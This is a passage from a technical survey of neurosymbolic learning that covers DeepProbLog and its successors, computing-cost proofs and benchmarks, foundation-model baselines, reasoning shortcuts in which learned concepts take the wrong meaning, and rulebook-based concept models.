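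People can edit the rules without changing the network, whereas a purely neural model that maps pairs of images to sums has no separate rules to edit. To add longer numbers, Manhaeve and colleagues wrote a few extra lines that turn a row of digit images into one number. The program reads the images from left to right, multiplying the running total by ten and adding the next digit, so a 3 followed by an 8 becomes 38. A network trained only on single-digit sums worked in the new program without further training, about as accurately as one trained on two-digit numbers.

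However, the guarantee applies only from the network's outputs onward. The network inside digit(Image,Digit) is as opaque as any other, and the design doesn't ensure that images with an output of 0.8 for "0" are 0s 80% of the time. Such errors also carry over to the most probable explanation of an alarm.

The rules may also be wrong. Suppose a fire can set off the alarm, but the author left out that rule. Training on recordings labelled only "alarm" or "no alarm" would then push the networks to report a burglary or an earthquake whenever there is a fire, because the program allows no other cause. Here the guarantee makes things worse by forcing an incorrect explanation onto the data. Someone who checks the program could notice the missing rule, which would be much harder in a purely neural model.

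The author also has to check the assumption that the facts are independent. If the probability of an earthquake depends on whether there is a burglary, the simple program gets the probabilities wrong. Derkinderen and colleagues fix this by using two networks for the seismic data, one that gives the probability of an earthquake when there is a burglary and one for when there is none. A rule then picks the network that applies. The facts remain independent because the rule expresses the dependence.

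### A common definition

DeepProbLog's calculation is one case of the general definition in which De Smet and De Raedt multiply a logic function by a belief function and add up the results over all worlds. In the digit example there are 100 worlds, one for each pair of digits. The logic function is 1 for the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 for the other 98. The belief function is the product of the two network outputs. The total is again 0.50.

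Other systems use different functions. De Smet and De Raedt work through seven systems in detail, including these four:

| System | Value of a statement in a world | Belief in the worlds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | true or false | product of independent probabilities |
| Neural Markov logic networks | true or false | higher for worlds that satisfy more heavily weighted formulas |
| Logic Tensor Networks | a degree between 0 and 1 | all of it on one world, which the networks determine |
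| Neural probabilistic soft logic | a degree between 0 and 1 | spread over many worlds according to formula weights |

In Logic Tensor Networks, the sum over worlds reduces to a single evaluation of the formula. This takes little compute, but it also means the result is not a probability over possible worlds. If the belief function is probabilistic and contains no neural network, the definition describes the older statistical relational models, which supports Marra and colleagues' claim that the two fields study much the same problem.

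The definition covers inference but not learning. It also doesn't directly cover the search for the most probable world, which needs a maximum instead of a sum. A more serious problem for interpretability is that it admits systems such as neural theorem provers, in which neural networks compute the truth values of the formulas themselves. De Smet and De Raedt acknowledge that this raises the question of what makes a system symbolic. In DeepProbLog a person can at least read the logic function, but if a neural network computes that function as well, calling the system neurosymbolic doesn't imply that any part of the calculation is readable.

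### DeepLog

Summing over all worlds, as the definition prescribes, is usually infeasible because it ignores the internal structure of both functions. DeepLog is the Leuven group's attempt to make the computation efficient. It works like a compiler for an ordinary programming language. A user writes a model in a high-level language such as DeepProbLog, a translator converts it into DeepLog's intermediate language, and the software turns that into circuits.

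In the intermediate language, every part of a formula has a label for its kind of value: true or false, a probability, or a fuzzy degree. The user also specifies how to convert one kind into another. In the alarm model of Derkinderen and colleagues, the logical part is either true or false in each world. A conversion turns true into 1 and false into 0, so the result can be multiplied by the probability of that world. To replace Boolean logic with fuzzy logic, the user changes only the label on the logical part. This let Derkinderen and colleagues run many variants of the same sudoku and addition tasks in one system.

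A working version of the software followed in May 2026. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of modules for PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, with each input and output labelled with what it represents. The software inserts the necessary conversions and checks for mismatches, such as a fuzzy degree where a module requires a probability. It runs the circuits on graphics processors, which makes them much faster than in the original DeepProbLog.

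One of their examples adds rules to the loss, using the same kind of penalty as the alarm example. A classifier predicts the classes A, B and C, where A and C each imply B, just as "sparrow" and "owl" each imply "bird". The programmer needs only a file with the two rules and a couple more lines in the training code.

The paper claims that DeepLog can reconstruct any existing neurosymbolic system with little code. Its worked examples cover this type of loss and Logic Tensor Networks, so for most of the 26 systems in De Smet and De Raedt's list, the claim is based on the general definition, not a worked example. DeepLog can't yet automatically find the best way to simplify an arbitrary formula.

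The guarantee that outputs follow the rules also depends on the compiler, because a mistake in knowledge compilation would produce a circuit that does not match the written rules. *XLOG* (2026), a more recent engine for graphics processors, addresses this risk with verified knowledge compilation, which its paper presents as the central technical result.

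## Accuracy and computing cost: complexity proofs and benchmark experiments

Adding handwritten digits was also DeepProbLog's first test. Manhaeve and colleagues compared the two-line addition program with a small purely neural model that looks at all the images and picks one of the possible sums. Both models learned from images labelled only with their sum:

| Task | Training examples | Purely neural model | DeepProbLog |
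|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

DeepProbLog's lead over the purely neural model was larger when there was less training data. For one-digit sums, the neural model had to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only had to learn ten digits. The 67.2% with 300 examples is an average over runs that varied by about 25 points, so the result depended partly on chance.

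DeepProbLog was also more robust to wrong labels than the purely neural model. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 60% of the one-digit sums with random numbers, the neural model's accuracy fell to 52.7% and DeepProbLog's only to 92.9%. With 80% replaced, the accuracies were 8.8% and 46.4%. Adding the "noisy" fact to the program raised DeepProbLog's 46.4% to 73.2%, because the program could then treat an unlikely sum as a wrong label.

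In another test, a sorting program went through a list in the usual order, but a network had to learn when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without a mistake. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, managed this only after training on lists of two or three numbers. When it was trained on lists of four, its accuracy on lists of 64 dropped to 21%.

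These results date from 2018 and 2019 and come from toy problems. The addition rule is correct, complete and takes no work to obtain, and the images are clean. The experiments show that a training signal can pass through the logic, and how much a correct rule helps when data are scarce. They provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write a complete rule.

Addition is an easy case in another respect too. In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) proved under what condition a network can learn concepts from final answers alone. They assume that the network already groups images of the same digit together and only has to learn which digit each group represents. Each training sum is then an equation, and the task is learnable exactly when the equations have a single solution. Addition meets this condition because two images from the same group must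 add up to twice their digit. A task whose answers show only whether two digits are equal would not, because any way of matching digits to groups would fit the data.

### Why the cost explodes

Two four-digit numbers consist of eight images with ten possible readings each, which makes 100 million possible worlds. If the answer is 3,916, reasoning backwards from it leaves only 3,917 possible pairs of numbers. But each digit added to both numbers multiplies the number of worlds by 100 and the number of pairs by about ten. Checking a single world is trivial, but adding up the probabilities of so many takes a lot of computation.

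Some problems have a structure that avoids this. People add long numbers column by column, and once they know the carry they can forget the columns to the right. Derkinderen and colleagues wrote a program that works this way. It got 85.0% of sums of two ten-digit numbers right, while a purely neural model got none. A network that read 99.2% of digits correctly would score about the same, since all twenty digits have to be right. The computing time per batch rose only from 5.2 milliseconds for one-digit numbers to 6.1 for ten-digit numbers. Derkinderen and colleagues caution that such a reduction is not possible in general.

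Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that computing exact gradients is, in general, as hard as weighted model counting. Each derivative is the difference between two query probabilities, so two rounds of weighted model counting are enough to compute it. Conversely, if a new fact *t* is added to a formula to make "the old formula and *t*", the derivative for *t* is the probability of the old formula. Weighted model counting is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

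Approximate gradients might be enough for training, but Maene and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a small relative error with high probability. No fast algorithm can therefore provide this guarantee for every formula unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. The error has to be relative because the true gradients can be tiny. An estimator that always returned zero would have a small absolute error, but the network would learn nothing from it.

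Simple sampling draws random worlds from the network's outputs and checks which ones satisfy the rule. At the start of training, this can waste almost all of the draws. When every digit has a probability of about 0.1, a random reading of two four-digit numbers adds up to 3,916 about once in 25,500 draws.

The problem gets easier as the network becomes confident, because one reading then holds nearly all the probability and a few draws will find it. Maene and colleagues proved that a guaranteed approximation takes only polynomial time once this happens. On four-digit addition, they saw it happen after about 700 training steps. They also proved that, in the worst case, the network must first be wrong about no more than a roughly fixed number of concepts, however many the problem has. On a large problem, training may never get that far, even if some of the concepts are labelled by hand.

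### WeightME and the trouble with cheap approximations

Maene and colleagues' own estimator, WeightME, draws only worlds that satisfy the formula, each in proportion to its probability. It then uses this expression for every fact:

∂ log *P* / ∂*p* = *s*/*p* − (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)

*P* is the probability of the formula, *p* is the network's probability for the fact, and *s* is the share of the sampled worlds in which the fact is true. In the ProbLog alarm program, a burglary has probability 0.1 and the alarm rings with probability 0.28. A burglary occurs in 0.10/0.28, or about 35.7%, of the cases in which the alarm rings. The expression gives 0.357/0.1 − 0.643/0.9, or about 2.86. The exact calculation gives the same answer, since the derivative of the alarm's probability is 0.8, and 0.8/0.28 is about 2.86.

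Under a mild condition, the number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the formula. The hard part is finding the samples, for which WeightME uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. The number of calls to the solver grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but a single call can still take a very long time.

Maene and colleagues tested the estimators on 274 formulas from model counting competitions, starting from random probabilities. They measured how closely the direction of each estimated gradient matched that of the exact one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. WeightME averaged between 0.72 and 0.82, depending on the competition year. The best of the fast methods, a fuzzy logic that multiplies truth values, averaged between 0.54 and 0.64. Plain sampling stayed close to 0 even with 10,000 draws.

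Maene and colleagues next used the fast methods to maximise the probability of 33 easier formulas. None of the methods succeeded consistently, so fast approximations can fail even on problems that exact solvers handle easily. The selection does favour exact methods, because the researchers used only formulas that exact solvers can handle. They also left WeightME out of this second test, since any method that finds a satisfying world passes it trivially. How well WeightME trains a network on images remains open.

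### Reusing circuits, restricting the language and using graphics processors

The oldest way to reduce computing time is to compile a circuit once and reuse it. In DeepProbLog's addition task, grounding and compiling took 0.01 seconds per example and evaluation took 0.002 seconds. In a simplified poker game, the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tried, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. DeepProbLog therefore replaces the images in a query with placeholders, so that all image pairs that add up to 8, for example, share a circuit. The 30,000 training examples then need only 19 circuits.

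*DeepStochLog* (Winters, Marra and colleagues, 2021) restricts the language instead. A DeepStochLog program is a grammar, a set of rules for building a sequence step by step, and neural networks can supply the rules' probabilities. The program chooses exactly one rule at each step, so derivations are mutually exclusive and the program can add their probabilities. This avoids ProbLog's computationally demanding step of separating overlapping cases. Winters and colleagues report that inference scales much better than in DeepProbLog.

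The drawback is that the modeller has to express the problem as a grammar, though this suits language tasks. *Valid Text-to-SQL Generation with Unification-based DeepStochLog* (2025) applies the method to translating questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. One of its networks estimates which table a question refers to.

One common method of approximate inference keeps only the *k* most probable ways of reaching the answer, which works if they hold most of the probability. Another, A-NeSI, trains a second neural network to imitate the inference. This is very fast, but if the second network also produces the final answer, the written rule no longer guarantees anything about that answer, which matters for verification. If the approximation is used only for training, the finished model can still take the most probable digits and apply the rule exactly, which takes little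 computation because it involves only one world.

Hardware was a separate obstacle. Graphics processors are fast when they do thousands of identical operations at once, but circuits are irregular, and earlier researchers had concluded that the two were a poor match. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) solved this by sorting the circuit into layers. Each layer contains only additions or only multiplications and takes its inputs from the layer just below. Where a value has to skip a layer, KLay inserts a node that passes it on unchanged. It also merges identical parts of the circuit. The processor can then compute a whole layer with two standard operations, one that fetches the inputs and one that adds or multiplies them in groups. Maene and colleagues report speedups of several orders of magnitude.

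DeepLog uses KLay. Its developers timed it against the original DeepProbLog on the addition task without the column-by-column shortcut. The times, in milliseconds per query, leave out compilation:

| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.041 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
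| 4 | no result | 196 | 54 |

Much of the speedup comes from better engineering. The original DeepProbLog handled examples one at a time, and Manhaeve and colleagues note in the DeepLog software paper that most neurosymbolic systems still run their logic on the CPU. But the speedup shrinks as the problem grows. On a CPU, DeepLog is about 560 times faster than DeepProbLog for one-digit numbers and 54 times faster for three-digit numbers. On a GPU, going from one digit to four makes a query almost 100,000 times slower, so faster hardware raises the limit by only a digit or two.

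### Two algorithms from 2026

*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) removed the need to differentiate the logic. The method alternates between two steps. First, a reasoning program uses the network's current predictions and the correct answer to compute how probable each digit is. In the earlier digit example, this gives "96% a 0" for the first image. Then the network trains on these probabilities as if they were ordinary labels.

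Seibt and colleagues proved that with exact inference the network receives the same gradients as in standard training. The advantage is that any reasoning program will do, including one that nobody can differentiate. For addition they used belief propagation, which passes probabilities back and forth between the columns and is exact for this task:

| Digits per number | Standard training | EM-NeSy |
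|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.2% in 2.2 minutes | 92.5% in 1.3 minutes |
| 15 | 72.8% in 7.9 minutes | 74.9% in 2.0 minutes |
| 100 | 11.6% in 36 minutes | 9.2% in 8.5 minutes |

With 100 digits per number, EM-NeSy also cut peak memory use from 91 to 36 gigabytes. The low accuracy at this length is compatible with good digit recognition, since a network that reads 98.8% of digits correctly gets all 200 right only about 9% of the time.

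The results were worse where inference was approximate. On 9×9 sudokus, belief propagation failed, and a sampling method that gives partial credit for each satisfied constraint reached 53%, hardly better than guessing. This method found shortest paths on 12×12 maps with 98.8% accuracy in seven minutes, while A-NeSI took more than seven hours to reach about the same accuracy. On 30×30 maps, the sampling method averaged 70%, with a spread of 36 points between runs. The older method I-MLE reached 93% on these maps but took almost four hours.

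*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), from a group in Grenoble, avoids building the whole formula. Its algorithm fixes one concept at a time and calls a routine to check whether the answer is already settled. In the two-image example again, the query is whether the digits add up to 1. The probabilities of a 0 or a 1 are 0.8 and 0.1 for the first image, and 0.2 and 0.6 for the second. If the first image is a 2 or higher, which has the remaining probability of 0.1, the sum cannot be 1, so the algorithm excludes that case without considering the second image. If the first is a 0, the second must be a 1, which contributes 0.48 and excludes another 0.32. The answer must then lie between 0.48 and 0.58. The algorithm can stop there with a certified range or continue to the exact value of 0.50.

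Valentin and colleagues report that on two-digit sums, exact DPNL needed 0.03 seconds of reasoning per example and DeepProbLog needed 0.48, and both were 91% accurate. DeepProbLog timed out at three digits. Exact DPNL finished four-digit sums with 83.2% accuracy at 6.1 seconds per example, and stopping early reduced the time to 0.27 seconds and the accuracy to 82.7%. On eight-digit sums, only the early-stopping version finished, with an average accuracy of 72% and a spread of 26 points. On 9×9 sudokus, that version reached 75.7% accuracy using a network that could already recognise the digits.

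The experiments did not compare DPNL with DeepLog. DeepLog answers exact four-digit queries in 54 milliseconds once it has compiled the circuit, but it ran on different hardware from DPNL.

### How far to trust the comparisons

A-NeSI appears in both of these papers, and on four-digit sums its accuracy is 93% in one and at most 66% in the other. Valentin and colleagues explain that they trained every system only briefly, and that A-NeSI does much better with more training. In their test on photographs of leaves, a network predicts the margin, shape and texture of a leaf, and a decision tree then names the species. There are only 120 combinations of these features, so exact inference is easy. DPNL reached 80.8% accuracy in about ten minutes, a simple sampling method 79.6% in seven minutes, and DeepProbLog 43.3% in about an hour. DPNL and DeepProbLog are both exact, so given the same rules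 they should compute the same probabilities, and the gap in their accuracy probably comes from the training settings or the software.

Manhaeve, Giannini and colleagues conclude in *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the variety of systems and benchmarks makes fair comparison difficult. They distinguish systems that use logic as constraints, systems that build fuzzy proofs and systems that build probabilistic proofs, and find that each family has its own strengths, which show in the tasks its developers choose. They use categories from an earlier comparison by Vermeulen and colleagues to class digit addition as "distant supervision", in which the labels are for the conclusion of the logic, not for the concepts, so high scores on addition are evidence about one kind of task.

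### Do large neural models make the rules unnecessary?

General-purpose models can now read images and text without task-specific training. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that this makes it largely pointless to train a special network through a logic program. They prompted models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify the concepts in each input, then passed these concepts to an ordinary program. On five benchmarks, they compared their best result with that of the best traditionally trained system.

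The trained systems led by 11 percentage points on sums of five digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on leaves. The prompted models led by 39 points on family relations in short stories and 15 on questions about pictures of objects. The gap narrowed as the prompted models got larger, and newer models outperform the ones tested, so the trained systems' leads are probably smaller now.

Some of those leads were also less impressive than they appear from the scores. When Stein and colleagues added slight noise to the leaf images, the trained system's score fell by 11 points and the prompted system's by 6. People judged that the trained system had identified the features correctly in only 16% of the leaves that it alone classified correctly.

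This is an argument much more against training networks through rules than against the rules themselves, because Stein and colleagues kept the program in both kinds of system. They hold that it makes large models more accurate and reliable. A small network trained through a rule is still useful where examples are few or computing time is short. Network size hardly matters for verification, because DeepProbLog's guarantee that the rule is applied correctly to the network's output also holds when the network is a large model. A large model that gives the sum directly may be right just as often, but its users can judge it only by its track record.

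## Do the learned concepts mean what their names say?

A model can give correct outputs that obey its rules even when its concepts don't match their names, as with the sudoku classifier that may swap its 2s and 3s. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

The smallest example uses two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and a label for whether the two digits differ. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability *p* of being a 1, and the second image a probability *q*. The probability that they differ is then

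*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

Another network, which classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, outputs 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*, and the formula gives the same result for these values. Both networks therefore have the same loss on every possible example. No amount of data labelled in this way can favour the correct one, so which one training produces depends on chance.

The swap doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the digits differ. But if a programmer reuses the swapped network for addition, it will compute 1 + 1 as 0. An explanation such as "they differ because the first is a 1 and the second is a 0" will also be wrong every time.

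### Early signs in DeepProbLog

Manhaeve and colleagues ran into this problem while testing DeepProbLog. In one task, the program received three images of digits and the rule that the third digit is the sum of the first two. The network quickly learned to classify every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule.

If the network gives every image of the same digit the same value, the only other reading that satisfies the rule for every sum up to 9 is one where every digit is 0. The value of a 2 must be twice the value of a 1, and the value of a 9 must be nine times the value of a 1. No digit is larger than 9, so the value of a 1 can only be 0 or 1.

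Manhaeve and colleagues removed the unwanted reading with an entropy penalty, which is high when the network's average output over a batch of images concentrates on a few digits. With a penalty weight of 2, the network still classified every image as 0. It sometimes learned the digits with a weight of 4, and did so consistently with a weight of 8.

The penalty works here because the unwanted reading puts all images into one class. It does not help against a network that swaps 0 and 1, since that network uses both classes as evenly as a correct one. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a rule trivially from satisfying it with a different meaning. For example, a network that never reports a burglary trivially satisfies the rule "if there is a burglary, the alarm rings".

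Swaps appeared in an experiment with coins. Each synthetic image showed two coins and had the label "same" or "different". Two networks each had to pick out one coin and classify it as heads or tails. Four solutions fit such labels equally well, because either network can take either coin, and both can exchange heads and tails. Manhaeve and colleagues trained the networks 100 times in each setting, adding a few examples in which one coin also had a heads-or-tails label:

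| Examples with an extra label | Runs with the intended meaning | Runs with another meaning that fits | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without extra labels, 44 runs found a solution, and 11 of them found the intended one, exactly the quarter expected by chance. Ten extra labels were enough for nearly all runs to learn the intended meanings, and they also made training much more likely to succeed at all. However, the concepts were two kinds of coin, which are among the easiest to learn.

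In a simplified poker game, the network saw four cards and learned from the chances of a win, a loss or a draw. Six of the ten runs classified every card correctly. The other four misread some cards, for instance by swapping queens and aces or by reading both queens and kings as kings. It seems more likely that training got stuck in these runs than that the network learned a shortcut in the strict sense, because confusing high cards with low ones should also make the predicted chances wrong.

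### Counting the readings that fit

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) develop a general theory of shortcuts. They define a shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. When such a shortcut exists, the training labels are not enough to determine the true concepts, and more labels of the same kind may not help.

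Their main result counts the assignments that fit. Let *g* be a true combination of concepts, such as "first image 0, second image 1", and let β be the rule that turns a combination into a label. A mapping α says how the network reads each true combination. It fits if the reading always leads to the right label:

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data

One of the fitting mappings is the intended one, and the others are shortcuts. In the two-image task, 00 and 11 mean "same" while 01 and 10 mean "different". A network that looks at both images at once can read each "same" pair as 00 or 11 and each "different" pair as 01 or 10. With two possible readings for each of the four pairs, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in their overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*,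 that if the network reads each image separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

The numbers grow very fast. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, work out the case of three bits with a label for whether the number of 1s is odd. Each of the two labels fits four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 fitting mappings. They also give formulas for two remedies. One is to label the concepts themselves in some of the eight combinations. The other is a reconstruction penalty, which requires that a second network can redraw the input from the concepts, so that no two combinations may share a reading. The formulas give these numbers of fitting mappings, including the intended one:

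| Combinations with concept labels | Without reconstruction | With perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 65,536 | 576 |
| 4 (two for each answer) | 256 | 4 |
| 6 (three for each answer) | 16 | 1 |
| all 8 | 1 | 1 |

In their 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues tested whether training ends in a shortcut, since a large count does not prove that it will. They trained models on data that contained every combination until 30 predicted the labels almost perfectly. When one network read the whole input at once, all 30 DeepProbLog models learned a shortcut in the three-bit task, and 29 of 30 did when adding two handwritten digits. When the network read each part separately, none learned a shortcut in either task. Swapping 0 and 1 keeps the label correct with two bits but not with three, because flipping three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

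This is good news for the addition experiments with DeepProbLog, in which one network reads each image in turn. But even here, a low label error only loosely limits the concept error. The overview by Marconato and colleagues cites a proof that, with two images per example, the concept error is at most of the order of the square root of the label error. If 1% of the sums are wrong, around 10% of the digits could therefore be misread.

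The theory also implies that switching to another neurosymbolic system does not solve the problem. Two systems with the same rule, data and kind of concept network allow the same definite mappings, whether their logic is probabilistic or fuzzy. For DeepProbLog and other probabilistic systems, ruling out all definite shortcuts also rules out the uncertain ones that mix several readings, if each input has definite concepts and these determine the label.

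A modeller can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss uses an approximate model counter to estimate how many there are. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for alternative readings as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Both approaches work from the rules and the concepts, so they can indicate that a task allows shortcuts, but not which reading a trained network has learned.

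### Pedestrians and red lights

The standard example of a harmful shortcut is a self-driving car with a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its "red light" output also responds to pedestrians, and its "pedestrian" output responds to nothing. The car still stops whenever it should, even on test data with every combination of lights and pedestrians. But when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that there is a red light.

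The error becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the vehicle may drive on in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians. When there is a pedestrian, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would have the same flaw if "pedestrian" in the proof meant the output of this network.

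Marconato and colleagues looked for such errors in BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes. The model had to predict which of four actions were possible, such as moving forward or turning left, from 21 yes-or-no concepts. They measured actions and concepts with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

| Training method | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
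|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog with action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept network trained on concept labels alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |

DeepProbLog predicted actions best when trained without concept labels, but its concept score was then at its lowest. Shortcuts explain only part of that low score, because these scenes are difficult. Even the network trained only on concept labels reached just 60.3. The gap of about 21 points between that network and plain DeepProbLog is a better measure of the effect of shortcuts.

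For turning left, the model treated different situations as the same even with concept labels. Human annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in many scenes that contained them.

Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that a model with shortcuts still predicts as accurately as one with correct concepts, and that its predictions still obey the rules. In one simulated game, an agent must fetch a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. It can confuse the two objects without losing reward because it needs both. The confusion matters when someone wants an explanation or gives the agent a task that involves only the gem.

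### What the remedies cost

Processing each part of the input separately takes almost no extra work when the parts are already separate images. In a photograph of a street, another program must first find the objects, and it will make mistakes. An entropy penalty also takes little extra work, but it only spreads the outputs over the concepts and cannot ensure that they are the right ones. Reconstruction prevents the network from merging concepts but requires training a second network. That is feasible for handwritten digits but hard for street scenes, where a pedestrian may take up a small part of the picture.

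Marconato and colleagues tried these penalties, and labels for some concepts, on an addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Eight pairs had two even digits and eight had two odd ones. A network can then exchange even and odd digits without getting any sum wrong, for example by reading a 4 and an 8 as a 5 and a 7. DeepProbLog read each image separately and got these scores:

| Added to the training | F1 for sums | F1 for digits |
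|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 |
| entropy penalty | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| entropy penalty and concept labels | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| all three | 95.4 | 96.2 |

No single remedy worked. The entropy penalty alone improved the sums but left the digits completely wrong. The best combination depends on the system. With the entropy penalty and concept labels, Logic Tensor Networks reached a digit score of 98.6, while a model with the logic in its loss reached only 41.5.

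Learning several tasks at once requires labels for each task but not for the concepts. On another small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0.0 when it learned sums, 37.6 when it learned products and 99.8 when it learned both. A sum of 9 can come from five pairs of digits, but a product of 20 can come only from a 4 and a 5. The extra task has to be well chosen, because some tasks, such as asking which digit is larger, would remove only some of the wrong readings.

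Sometimes an expert can add a rule instead. For example, a rule that red and green lights are never on together helps to distinguish red lights from pedestrians, as long as the data include pedestrians at green lights. An expert can't do this for addition, because the rule is already complete.

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it usually takes the most work. In the worst case, people must label every combination of concepts, which means about two million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts. Large pretrained models could do the labelling, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that these models get even some basic visual concepts wrong.

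Andolfi and Giunchiglia's *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling work by using prototypes. People label a few examples of each concept, and the network assigns a new input to the concept whose examples it most resembles. This greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if the network's internal representations of each concept form a separate cluster. In the overview's comparison, prototypes and full concept labels each prevented all shortcuts on digit tasks and artificial scenes, but not on the driving data.

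### Models that report their own doubt

If some shortcuts remain, a model could at least indicate which concepts are unreliable. Ordinary neurosymbolic models tend to assign very high confidence to wrong concepts, partly because of the independence assumption from the alarm example.

In the earlier two-image task, when the images show a 1 followed by a 0, the labels support "1, 0" and "0, 1" equally, so each reading should get a probability of 50%. A network that treats the images as independent can only represent this uncertainty by giving each digit a probability of 50% in each image. But that also gives "0, 0" and "1, 1" a probability of 25% each, so the probability that the digits differ falls from 100% to 50%. The network can only predict the label well by giving one reading a probability close to 100%.

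A method called bears avoids this by training several concept networks, usually five to ten, and rewarding them for different readings. In the driving example, one network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might do the opposite. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree. NeSyDM, a newer method, needs only one model, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones.

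Neither method removes a shortcut, but both show people where concept labels are most needed. In experiments with BEARS, choosing examples to label in this way corrected the concepts with fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary model's uncertainty.

### Letting a network choose from a list of rules

Concept-based models start from labelled concepts and usually learn the rule, the reverse of DeepProbLog. In the basic type, the concept bottleneck model, one network predicts named concepts from an image, such as "red" and "round", and a second component uses only these concepts to predict the answer, such as "apple". The concept names are more trustworthy than in DeepProbLog because people have labelled the concepts in the training data.

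The second component is harder to get right. People can read a linear formula or a small decision tree, but these may be too simple for the task, and a neural network would make the reasoning opaque again. Concepts can also leak information. If the first network passes on "red" as 0.62 instead of true, the second component can learn to treat 0.62 and 0.67 differently. The decimals can then carry information about the image that is unrelated to its colour.

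Some models represent each concept by a long list of numbers, called an embedding. This improves accuracy, but Debot, Giannini and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) that it is unclear what information the embeddings contain.

Giuseppe Marra of KU Leuven has worked on two designs intended to stay accurate without being opaque. The Deep Concept Reasoner, which he developed with Pietro Barbiero and others in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), uses embeddings only to construct a logical rule, which it then evaluates on the truth values of the concepts. A person can read the rule behind any prediction but can't inspect all the rules in advance, because the network constructs a new one for each input.

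David Debot (also at KU Leuven), Marra and their colleagues solved this with the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which stores a fixed number of learned rules in a rulebook. Each rule marks every concept as required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant. A neural network called the selector uses the input to give each rule a probability of being selected. The model then evaluates the rules on the predicted concepts.

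Suppose the rulebook for "apple" contains "red and not square" and "not red and not square". For one image, the concept network gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "square" 0.1, and the selector gives the two rules probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The first rule is true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of "apple" is therefore 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.09, or about 0.67.

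Training adjusts the concept network, the selector and the rules together. An extra term in the training objective rewards rules that resemble the positive examples for which the selector chooses them, so that each rule describes a typical case. If one rule has to cover several different cases, the term favours marking the concepts that differ between them as irrelevant.

Users can also add their own rules. Debot and colleagues gave the model a rulebook too small for digit addition, so it learned some wrong rules. When they added correct rules halfway through training, the model started using them and corrected the ones it had already learned.

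### Checking the rulebook before use

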